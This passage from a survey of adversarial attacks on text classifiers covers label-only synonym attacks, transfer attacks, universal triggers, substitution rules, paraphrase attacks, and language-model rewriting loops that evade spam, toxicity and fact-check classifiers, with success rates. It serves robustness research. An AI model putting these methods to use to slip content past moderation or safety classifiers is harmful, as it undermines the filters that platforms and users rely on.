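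Suppose the random stage turns the review into "A drab movie with a frail screenplay", and the model labels it "positive". (The example ignores the 30% limit because the text is so short.) Restoring "film" and "script" leaves the label wrong, so the attack keeps both original words. Restoring "dull" or "weak" would change the label back to "negative", so "drab" and "frail" stay for now. The genetic search then finds that "flimsy" is closer to "weak" than "frail" is and still fools the model. The attack produces the same text as TextFooler without using the model's probabilities.

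The method works because the attacker can compute similarity without querying the victim model. Similarity guides the search, and the model's label is only needed to check that each edited text is still misclassified. In attacks on BERT using IMDB reviews, the edited reviews differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after the random stage. Restoring original words cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic search cut it to 3.1%. Average similarity rose from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.89.

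Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which uses only the predicted label, reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 7.4% while changing 10.7% of the words. TextFooler, which uses the predicted probabilities, had reduced it to 11.5% while changing 16.7% of the words. On IMDB, the label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler.

The comparison with TextFooler doesn't show that probabilities are useless to an attacker, because the two attacks differ in other ways. TextFooler can't undo a swap, whereas the label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues devotes most of its search to undoing them. TextFooler also rejects candidates below a minimum sentence similarity, while the label-only attack maximises similarity but sets no minimum, and discards only texts with more than 25% of their words changed. The label-only search also takes many queries. It runs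 for up to 100 rounds with a population of 30, and a single mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of its 50 neighbours.

### Label-only attacks with a limited number of queries

Later label-only attacks are designed to keep the text more similar to the original while using fewer queries. TextHoaxer (2022) represents the edits as a matrix of shifts in the embedding space and improves the matrix using gradients estimated from the model's predicted labels. Its objective rewards similarity and penalises large shifts and changes to many words.

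*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the random start but recomputes the similarities after restoring each word, because each restored word changes how much the others matter. Maheshwary and colleagues compute the order of restoration only once.

It then improves the words that are still changed. For each one, it tests five random synonyms and keeps the most similar text that still fools the model. Call the chosen word $\bar{w}$, with embedding $v_{\bar{w}}$ and similarity $\bar{s}$. The attack draws five synonyms of $\bar{w}$, with embeddings $v_j$, and computes the similarity $s_j$ that each would give. It combines them into a direction:

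$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j (v_j - v_{\bar{w}}), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{\sum_{l=1}^{5} |s_l - \bar{s}|}.$$

If one synonym would raise the similarity by 0.03, another would lower it by 0.01 and the rest would leave it unchanged, the synonyms' weights are 0.75, −0.25 and zero. The direction $u$ points towards the helpful synonym and away from the harmful one. The attack then looks for a candidate in this direction that keeps the wrong label. Computing $u$ requires no queries to the classifier because it uses only the sentence encoder.

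Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per text against BERT. Each cell below shows the average similarity to the original and the share of changed words:

| Attack | MR | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 0.625; 14.5% | 0.605; 17.8% | 0.832; 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.673; 11.9% | 0.632; 15.8% | 0.847; 5.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.742; 11.1% | 0.738; 11.0% | 0.892; 3.6% |

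HQA-Attack did best on every dataset. The limit hurt the oldest method, which had changed only 10.7% of the words in MR in its own test, where the limit was looser. Much of HQA-Attack's advantage on long texts comes from restoring original words. When Liu and colleagues removed that stage in a test against WordCNN on IMDB, the share of changed words rose from 3.3% to 17.2%. When they instead replaced the directed search with a random choice of synonym, it rose only to 3.9%.

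BERT's after-attack accuracy was 1.0% on MR, 2.8% on AG News and 0.1% on IMDB under every attack. The attacks share a random first stage that determines whether they succeed, and the later stages only improve the text, so after-attack accuracy can't distinguish a good method from a bad one in this kind of test. It also isn't comparable with TextFooler's, because a barely related text counts as a success here. Against WordCNN on MR, for example, the first stage alone changed 39.2% of the words and left a similarity of 0.18.

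*LimeAttack* (2023) criticises this reliance on the random start, arguing that a poor start limits both the success rate and the quality of the result. It instead builds up its edits from the original text. The random start is still common, though. Guo and colleagues used Maheshwary and colleagues' version for every label-only attack in their 2026 comparison. Their quality score weights similarity at 75% and fluency at 25%.

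With equal numbers of queries, a label-only attack can compete with attacks that use the classifier's probabilities. *TextHacker* (2022) describes a search that learns from earlier attempts which words matter. With 2,000 queries per text, it beat both a genetic search and a particle swarm on most combinations of test set and model, although both had access to the probabilities. In another test, with 500 queries, it still beat the genetic search but fell behind the swarm. Such population searches can lose the advantage of having probabilities because they use many queries on texts they later discard.

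Liu and colleagues also tested three label-only attacks on commercial services from Google and Alibaba, using 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and allowing 350 queries for each. On Google's service, HQA-Attack reached an average similarity of 0.818, compared with 0.761 for TextHoaxer, while changing almost the same share of words (7.12% versus 7.18%). On Alibaba's service, the similarities were 0.834 and 0.783, and both attacks changed about 6.2% of the words.

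## Reusing attacks on another model: transfer and substitution rules

The attacks described so far search for edits that fool one particular model. A transfer attack finds its edits on a different model, the source. The source may be a classifier that the attacker trained at home and can query without limit, so the victim's owner might see only one attempt per text. The usual measure of success is the transfer rate. If $A_s$ is the set of adversarial examples found against source $s$, the transfer rate to victim $t$ is the share of them that $t$ also gets wrong:

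$$r(s,t) = \frac{|\{x' \in A_s : \hat{y}_t(x') \neq y\}|}{|A_s|}.$$

### TextFooler's examples on other models

Jin and colleagues collected the texts that TextFooler had used to fool one model and gave them to two others. They did this for IMDB and for SNLI, a three-class entailment test. InferSent and ESIM are neural networks for entailment.

| Test set | Built against | Accuracy of the other two models |
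|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, WordLSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

BERT's accuracy was 90.9% on unedited IMDB reviews and barely fell on the edited ones, all of which had fooled the convolutional network. On SNLI, the three models scored between 84.3% and 89.4% on unedited pairs, and each lost more than 20 points on the edited pairs.

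Transfer on IMDB is probably weak partly because TextFooler stops at the first text that changes the source model's prediction. That text may be only just across the source model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary is different. The attack on WordCNN also changed only 3.5% of the words in a review, which left plenty of other evidence for BERT to use.

SNLI sentences average eight words, so swapping one word can remove much of the evidence and can also change the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a premise about a running kid in a red hat implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". When people labelled TextFooler's SNLI texts, only 85% of their labels matched those for the originals. Some of the apparent transfer on SNLI may therefore come from models that responded correctly to a change in meaning.

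Jin and colleagues tested examples built against BERT, their most accurate model, on four other models. Only ESIM did worse on these than on the other transferred examples. WordCNN did worse on reviews built against WordLSTM, and InferSent did worse on pairs built against ESIM. These figures don't support their conclusion that examples built against the most accurate model transfer best.

### Which differences between models matter

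In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied transfer among 63 classifiers that varied in architecture, word embeddings, number of layers and tokenisation (words, pieces of words or single characters). They attacked 1,000 texts per source model with PWWS and with the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, restricting both to WordNet synonyms, then tested 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other models.

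Some victims are easier to fool than others whatever the source. To allow for this, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each model from different random starting points and measured the transfer between them. They then measured how far the rate fell below this baseline, in percentage points, when source and victim differed in one property:

| Property that differs | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
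|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in every column. A plausible reason is that a word-based model represents a rare synonym with a single vector that training has barely adjusted, while a model that works with pieces of words can build the synonym from familiar parts. The same swap would then give the two models very different inputs. But the differences were far smaller under the genetic attack, so the choice of attack also has a large effect.

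Transfer is asymmetric. In the PWWS test on AG News, examples built against the convolutional and recurrent networks fooled BERT-family models only 17% to 19% of the time, compared with about 35% in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, while the others often rely on a few keywords, so changing those words fools them more easily.

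Models can also share errors because they learned from the same texts. Yuan and colleagues measured the association between a word $w$ and a label $z$ as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) = \frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)},$$

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. (The usual definition takes the logarithm of this ratio.) In the MR training data, "toilet" has an association of zero with positive reviews, and "bathroom" has an association of zero with negative ones. A model trained on these reviews may learn that bathrooms are a good sign, whatever its architecture.

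To test this, Yuan and colleagues chose swaps using only these word counts, without running any model. With up to 30% of the words changed, the swaps succeeded on 79.0% of MR sentences and 39.6% of AG News items, averaged over all 63 models. Much of the transfer on MR therefore seems to come from chance patterns in a small training set, which an attacker with similar training data can exploit without querying the victim model.

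### Transfer by sampling many texts

One transferred text gives the attacker one chance, but GBDA can supply as many as the attacker wants by drawing repeatedly from its matrix of token probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues used GPT-2 as the source. They drew up to 1,000 texts from each matrix and sent them to a BERT classifier until one received the wrong label. Each cell below gives BERT's after-attack accuracy, the average number of queries and the similarity to the original:

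| Test set | GBDA, built on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8%; 107; 0.69 | 10.6%; 213; 0.63 | 12.6%; 357; 0.57 |
| Yelp | 2.6%; 43; 0.83 | 5.1%; 273; 0.77 | 6.6%; 743; 0.74 |
| IMDB | 8.5%; 116; 0.92 | 11.4%; 454; 0.86 | 13.6%; 1,134; 0.86 |

GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy more than the other two attacks did and used fewer queries. It needed only BERT's labels, while the other two need its probabilities. Matrices built on GPT-2 also worked against ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, reducing their accuracy on these test sets to between 5.9% and 17.4%.

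These results look very different from TextFooler's transfer to BERT on IMDB, but the tests also differ. Each TextFooler example got one try, while GBDA succeeds if any of 1,000 texts fools the target model. GBDA also keeps optimizing until a wrong class leads by a set margin, so it doesn't stop just past the source model's decision boundary.

The edits that transferred were also larger. On AG News, the average similarity was 0.90 when GBDA attacked GPT-2, but 0.69 for the texts it used against BERT. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that a weaker penalty on changes in meaning made their texts transfer better. As with SNLI, some of this improvement may be because changing a text's meaning can change its correct label.

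### SEP-Attack: four sources and ten tries

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, cut the number of tries to ten by choosing the texts more carefully. They use four source models at once. To attack BERT, for example, they combine ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. With a weight $w_n$ for each source, the combined confidence in the correct label $y$ is

$$\delta(x') = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \left( F_{n,y}(x') - \max_{k \neq y} F_{n,k}(x') \right),$$

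where $F_{n,k}$ is the probability that source $n$ gives to class $k$. A low value means that the sources lean towards a wrong answer. The attacker doesn't know which source most resembles the victim, so the attack uses four sets of weights that differ as much as possible. For each set, it repeats these steps ten times:

1. It deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then draws a replacement order that favours important words.
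2. It replaces words in that order with the synonyms that lower $\delta$ the most, until the text exceeds its permitted distance from the original.
3. It restores original words, starting with those whose return leaves $\delta$ lowest, until the text is back within the limit.

This produces 40 candidate texts. The attack then makes small synonym changes to each one and averages the resulting values of $\delta$. A text that fools the sources only in one exact wording will probably fail on another model, so the attack picks the ten candidates with the lowest averages. It sends those to the victim and succeeds if any of them fools it.

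These are the success rates against BERT, with those of TextFooler and the same group's HQA-Attack for comparison:

| Test set | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | HQA-Attack, 100 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 61.4% | 47.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 33.0% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 34.4% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 27.8% | 7.1% |

The query limit accounts for much of the gap on long texts. On a 215-word review, TextFooler uses all 100 queries to rank the words before it replaces any. The MR figures may be unreliable for a different reason, which is that the convolutional network in this test may have been trained on some of the test sentences. It classified 94.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 79.9% for the one trained by Jin and colleagues.

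SEP-Attack also worked on commercial services. On 100 Yelp reviews, it succeeded in 75.3% of attempts against Google's service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, compared with 37.1% and 59.8% for the best competing attacks.

Choosing the weights and candidates carefully adds little to the attack's success rate. On AG News, the full attack had a success rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection step. Most of the attack's strength presumably comes from combining several sources and from replacing more words than necessary, then restoring some.

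The success rates include texts with serious changes in meaning and grammar, as the published examples show. A restaurant's "great pho" became "whopping pho", an "engaging story" became an "implicate story", and a character "challenged with decisions" became one "disproved with decisions". "Good performances" became "adequate performances", which makes the review less favourable.

### Universal triggers

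The same edit can also work on many texts. A universal trigger is a fixed string of words that changes a model's answer when an attacker adds it to almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label $\tilde{y}$:

$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ L(\tilde{y}, F(t; x)) \right],$$

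where $(t; x)$ is the text $x$ with the trigger in front. The search starts with a string such as "the the the". It then replaces the words using HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over a batch of texts.

For movie reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive reviews cut a recurrent network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues built the triggers using two models and held out a third model. Adding the single word "nobody" to the second sentence cut all three models' accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less.

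The word "nobody" succeeds because it has the strongest association with the label "contradiction" of any word in SNLI's second sentences, and any model trained on the data can learn this shortcut. This supports Yuan and colleagues' finding that shared training data makes errors transfer.

Triggers show what a model relies on, but they make poor adversarial examples when an attack must preserve meaning and grammar. A reader would notice "zoning tapping fiennes" at once, and "nobody" can change what a sentence claims. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used a text generator to produce more natural phrases. One of them, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%.

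Raters judged 44% of attack texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text. New triggers built on a recurrent network also transferred to BERT, lowering its accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. But even a fluent trigger adds a claim that the reviewer never made. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) continues the search for sensible, natural phrases to use in attacks on sentiment classifiers.

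### Semantically equivalent rules

A substitution rule also applies to many texts, but it changes words that are already there. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, build such rules from paraphrases. They translate a sentence into Portuguese and French and back again, which gives a probability $P(x' \mid x)$ for each possible paraphrase $x'$. The score

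$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

compares the paraphrase with the sentence itself, so that scores for different sentences are on the same scale. A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008, a threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set with the help of human judgements.

When a paraphrase with the same meaning changes the model's answer, the method turns the change into a replacement rule, such as "movie" to "film". It also generates versions of the rule that include neighbouring words or parts of speech. It discards rules that produce equivalent sentences less than 90% of the time, then selects a short list that causes many different errors. People decide which of those rules to keep.

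Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a small sentiment classifier. Changing "movie" to "film" reversed 2% of its correct predictions, and changing "is" to "was" reversed 4%. The second rule changes the tense, but a reader would still recognise "Ray Charles was legendary" as praise.

In one study, 26 people trained in machine learning or language processing accepted an average of 17.3 of 20 proposed rules for sentiment. The accepted rules, at most ten per person, reversed 10.9% of the model's correct predictions, while rules the participants wrote themselves reversed 3.3%. When Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the model on texts edited with the accepted rules, its error rate on such edits fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. They tested the rules only on the model that produced them, so the results don't show whether the rules transfer to other models.

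Yuan and colleagues designed their substitution rules to transfer between models. For every possible synonym swap in the training texts, they measured how much it lowered the correct label's score and raised the others' across an ensemble of six models. Each swap became a rule, ranked separately for each label by its average effect. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-ranked rules without querying the target model. On AG News, this succeeded on 69.0% of texts, averaged over all 63 models. PWWS succeeded on 69.1% but used 176 queries per text. Against the BERT family, the rules succeeded on 33.0% of texts and PWWS on 33.2%.

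Some of the edited news items fooled all 63 models, but they read strangely. WordNet synonyms of the wrong sense turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush" and "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web".

### Singh and Joshi's trigger words

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) use a gradient search to find trigger words, which they put inside the text, either in place of a similar word or in front of one. They then turn the successful replacements into rules and try them on other models. They describe the attacks as preserving both meaning and grammar.

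The search looks for words that fit a part-of-speech pattern, such as an adjective followed by a noun. At each step, it replaces the current trigger word, with embedding $e$, by the word whose embedding is

$$\arg\min_{e' \in V} \; (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L,$$

where $V$ is the set of embeddings in the vocabulary and $L$ is the loss for the text's original label. This formula contradicts the description in the paper, which says that triggers should increase the loss. In the earlier example with "good", the formula would choose "solid", which lowers the estimated loss, rather than "fine", which raises it.

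Singh, Joshi and colleagues based their search on the one by Wallace and colleagues, which probably explains the mistake. Wallace and colleagues also minimise a loss, but they use the loss for the wrong label. If there are only two classes and $p$ is the probability of the correct one, the loss is $-\log p$ for the correct label and $-\log(1-p)$ for the wrong one, so lowering one raises the other. The formula should therefore either use the wrong label or maximise the loss. We can't tell from the results which version the program used, because the attack later tests each candidate on the classifier and could find some that work even after a bad search.

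### Filtering the words for "additional sound"

One negative review of an audio product contains the sentence "I bought these to have additional sound outside". The attack finds the pair "additional sound" and looks for trigger adjectives to replace "additional". A replacement must have the same polarity as the original word, so a positive word can't replace a negative one. The cosine similarity between the two words' GloVe word vectors must also exceed 0.45.

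Sixteen words pass, including "extra", "full", "many" and "few". The attack tries them in the review, and the paper lists four as potential replacements that can change the classifier's answer. BERT then estimates how probable each one is in the sentence when "additional" is hidden, and the attack keeps only words with a probability above 0.001:

| Candidate | BERT probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
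| extra | 0.01442 | Yes |
| full | 0.00021 | No |
| total | 0.00005 | No |
| many | 0.00004 | No |

"Extra sound" is a good replacement for "additional sound", and the BERT filter correctly removes "many sound". The first two filters are much weaker and let through "few", which is closer to an opposite of "additional" than a synonym. GloVe doesn't push opposites apart as counter-fitted embeddings do.

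For insertion, the search looks for pairs of an adverb and an adjective. If a pair's adjective is similar enough to one in the review, the attack puts the adverb in front of the review's adjective, subject to the same BERT filter. In one review, changing "not beneficial" to "not enormously beneficial" in a description of a navigation device lowered the probability of the negative class from 0.76 to 0.35. The edit is grammatical, but it softens the complaint, because the new wording allows that the device has some use.

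### Results on Amazon reviews

Singh, Joshi and colleagues tested the attacks on Amazon reviews of electronics, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The convolutional network they attacked started with an accuracy of 90.1%. They tried six kinds of replacement:

| Pattern | Word replaced | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | Adjective | 86.2% |
| Adjective and noun | Noun | 87.2% |
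| Adverb and adjective | Adjective | 87.6% |
| Adverb and adjective | Adverb | 87.9% |
| Verb and noun | Verb | 88.7% |
| Verb and noun | Noun | 89.2% |

Inserting an adverb before an adjective lowered accuracy to 87.2%, and inserting an adjective after an adverb lowered it to 86.2%. These drops are small compared with those from TextFooler, but each attack changes only words that fit one pattern.

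The successful replacements then became general rules, such as "good [noun]" to "fantastic [noun]". Applying a rule requires no access to the victim. Singh, Joshi and colleagues applied the rules to a recurrent network (LSTM) and to DistilBERT, as well as to the original network:

| Words changed | Convolutional network | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
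| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

DistilBERT lost a third as much accuracy as the LSTM after one change, but slightly more than either of the other models after three. Singh, Joshi and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT resists single swaps because it represents each word partly through the words around it.

The rules clearly carried over to the other two models, but the test doesn't show how well they would work on new reviews, because Singh, Joshi and colleagues applied the rules to the same dataset they had collected them from. They also didn't compare the rules with random swaps of similar words, which might lower accuracy too. And since a change in accuracy is a net figure, it can hide reviews that a rule moved from the wrong class to the right one.

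### Do the rules preserve meaning?

The paper lists five of its rules:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| good [noun] | fantastic [noun] |
| nice [noun] | good [noun] |
| first [noun] | second [noun] |
| small [noun] | tiny [noun] |
| smooth [noun] | soft [noun] |

Replacing "first" with "second" changes the meaning. If a customer writes that the first pair of headphones broke, the edited review reports a different event. None of the filters is suited to catching this, because neither word is positive or negative, the two appear in similar contexts, and BERT often assigns both a high probability in the same sentence. The review's correct label would usually stay the same, so the classifier may still have made a mistake, but the edit doesn't preserve meaning.

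"Fantastic" is also stronger than "good". One negative review complained that it was difficult to find a station with "good reception". After the rule changed this to "fantastic reception", the probability of the negative class fell from 0.56 to 0.33. The edited review is still negative, so the new prediction is wrong, but the complaint is milder because a radio can work well without fantastic reception. The classifier had also only slightly favored the negative class before the edit, so a small shift was enough to change its prediction.

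"Tiny" is also stronger than "small", and a "soft" sound differs from a "smooth" one. Only replacing "nice" with "good" comes close to preserving the meaning in most reviews. The rules are better evidence that a classifier is sensitive to single adjectives than that it fails on paraphrases.

Singh, Joshi and colleagues used a single dataset and report no human ratings of meaning, grammar or label. They acknowledge that their experiments are limited. Having people check a short list of rules can be quick, as participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study took an average of 5.4 minutes to evaluate the sentiment rules.

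## Rewriting whole sentences and attacking language-model classifiers

A paraphrase attack rewrites a whole sentence instead of swapping single words, so it can reorder clauses or turn a statement into a question. The result often reads more naturally than synonym swaps, but the attacker has less control over its meaning. Language models can now write these paraphrases. They can also serve as classifiers, so some recent tests use one language model to attack another.

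### Back-translation and controlled paraphrase

A simple way to paraphrase a text is to translate it into another language and back, as Ribeiro and colleagues did to build their replacement rules. Translation systems are trained to produce fluent sentences, so the attack needs no synonym list or separate grammar filter. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, translated English sentences into Czech and back. The results tended to keep the original structure and differed mainly in word choice.

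They therefore built a neural network, SCPN, that changes the structure on purpose. It takes a sentence and a target parse, which describes how the phrases of the new sentence should nest inside one another. To train it, Iyyer and colleagues ran a parser on more than 50 million pairs of sentences and back-translations. The network learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the target parse. An attack then takes four steps:

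1. It picks a template, which is only the top two levels of a parse, such as "prepositional phrase, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase".
2. A separate network expands the template into a full parse.
3. SCPN rewrites the sentence to fit that parse.
4. A filter discards the result if it shares too little wording with the original or if the vectors of the two sentences are too far apart.

The template in step 1 turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". This preserved the meaning and grammar but changed a sentiment classifier's prediction.

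Iyyer and colleagues gave each method ten paraphrases per text and no feedback from the victim model, a recurrent network. The attack succeeded if any of the ten changed a correct answer. They then asked people to label samples of the adversarial paraphrases. SICK is a set of short sentence pairs for textual entailment:

| Test set | Method | Texts with a successful attack | Paraphrases that kept the original label |
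|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| SST | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

Deliberately changing the structure fooled the classifier far more often, and on SST it also produced a higher share of valid examples. But in a fifth to a third of the apparent errors, people no longer gave the text its original label.

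In a separate rating of 100 pairs, people judged 62% of SCPN's outputs and 65% of the back-translations to be grammatical paraphrases. About 18% of each were not paraphrases, and the rest were ungrammatical. Some failures came from forcing a sentence into an unsuitable structure. A question template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" In another case, SCPN dropped both adjectives from a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking".

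A paraphrase attack usually has to accept or reject the rewritten sentence as a whole, whereas a word-swapping attack can undo the one swap that damaged the meaning. Filters that compare an old word with its replacement don't help with paraphrases, because the words of the original and the paraphrase no longer line up.

### Language models and people as paraphrasers

A language model can revise a paraphrase after learning that it failed. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Llama 3.3 with human volunteers at this task. The target was a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive, with an accuracy of about 78% on its test stories. Attackers had up to ten attempts per story and saw the predicted class and its probability after each attempt.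 The instructions required them to preserve the meaning and grammar and keep the story roughly the same length.

Llama made 90.6% of the deceptive stories pass as truthful but only 4.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive. People succeeded about equally often in both directions, at 52.7% and 52.2%. The classifier's overall accuracy was nearly the same after Llama's attacks (46%) as after the human ones (48%), so an average over the two classes would hide how lopsided Llama's results were. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama makes the same general changes in both directions, and that these happen to make the classifier more likely to label a story truthful. If so, Llama's high success rate on deceptive stories comes more from its writing style than from finding edits that fool the classifier.

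Llama also broke the length rule. Pfründer and colleagues discarded 52 of its 330 attacks because at least one rewrite was more than 20 words shorter than the original. They then asked other people whether each remaining story followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites were rated as highly as the unedited stories, but the human rewrites were rated lower, so the researchers left out the 70 lowest-rated human attacks. This check would miss many changes of meaning, because a short summary omits most of a story's details.

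### What changes when the classifier is a prompted language model

A tester who attacks a prompted language model faces three complications. The service may return only words, which rules out attacks that need probabilities. The same text may get different answers on different runs. The wording of the instruction can affect the result as much as the wording of the text.

Random variation can make an attack look successful when its edits did nothing. Suppose a classifier gives a wrong answer with probability $p$ each time it processes a text, whatever the wording. If an attack tries $n$ harmless variants, the chance that at least one gets a wrong answer is

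$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question and returns a decision instead of prose. When they sent unchanged texts again, 0.17% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, an attack that tried 100 harmless variants of each text would appear to succeed on up to 16% of texts. The real figure is probably lower, since such errors tend to concentrate on a few borderline texts.

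To remedy this, they send the original and the final edited text three times each. They count an attack as successful only if at least two answers to the original are right and at least two to the edited text are wrong. If $p$ is 0.1, the chance of two or more wrong answers in three is $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, or 2.8%.

The noise also varies by task. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent unchanged texts to Jev eight times. Jev made no errors on the SST sentences it had first classified correctly, but it erred at least once on 3 of 30 questions about security incidents.

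*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) describes how rewording a prompt, even with a similar meaning, can significantly change a language model's performance. Lan and colleagues measured a related effect on attacks. They developed edited texts while Jev was choosing from a list of options, and 28.7% of those texts fooled it. When they put the same texts to Jev as yes-or-no questions, only 20.3% did.

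*perturber* (2026), which describes a library of text edits, gives a few cases in which an edit as small as a doubled space or a typo changed a language model's answer. These cases are illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

### Using the model's stated confidence

If a language model doesn't reveal its probabilities, an attacker may be able to ask how confident it is. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, asked the victim for 20 guesses at the label of a text, then for a confidence rating for each guess on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". More confident guesses earn their class more points. If $\alpha_c$ is the total for class $c$, the estimated probability of that class is

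$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

With 60 points for "positive" and 20 for "negative", the estimate for "positive" is 0.75. The rest is an ordinary greedy attack. It chooses up to five words at random, tries replacing them with their neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a swap if it lowers the estimate for the current class.

Formento and colleagues compared this with two label-only attacks, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack. These are the success rates against Llama-3-8B, a small language model. SST-2 is the two-class version of SST, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning:

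| Test set | Accuracy before | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| AG News | 61.6% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| StrategyQA | 60.2% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |

Stated confidence helped on all three sets and also gave the best results against Mistral-7B, another small model. Successful attacks on SST-2 took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. But these queries are slow because the model has to write out its guesses and ratings. The whole SST-2 test took 17.5 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for TextHoaxer.

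The highest success rate was on StrategyQA, where the model was right only 60% of the time before the attack. Many of its correct answers may have been close to guesses, which are easy to overturn. The method also requires the attacker to question the model directly, which isn't possible with a moderation service that puts each comment into a fixed prompt and returns only a label.

The swaps have the usual faults of word substitution. One successful attack changed a film's "refreshingly serious look at young women" to a "blithely serious heed at young women".

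### Guided rewriting in a loop

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, combined free rewriting with repeated feedback. Their attack uses only the victim's predicted label. In each of up to eight rounds, a language model generates an explanation for the victim's answer, plans a change and rewrites the text. The victim then classifies the new version, and a language model scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack succeeds if the label has changed and the similarity score is at least 6 or 7, depending on the model. Otherwise, it uses both results to plan the next attempt.

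A cheaper version skips the analysis and gives the rewriting model the same instructions each time. Sultana and colleagues compared both with PromptAttack, an earlier method that asks a language model mostly for small edits, such as typos and synonyms. They attacked only harmful or false texts that the victim had identified correctly. The false claims are political statements from the worst category of a fact-checking dataset:

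| Texts | GPT-4o, guided | GPT-4o, fixed instructions | Llama-3-70B, guided | Llama-3-70B, fixed instructions | PromptAttack, higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 1.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 0.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
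| False claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% |

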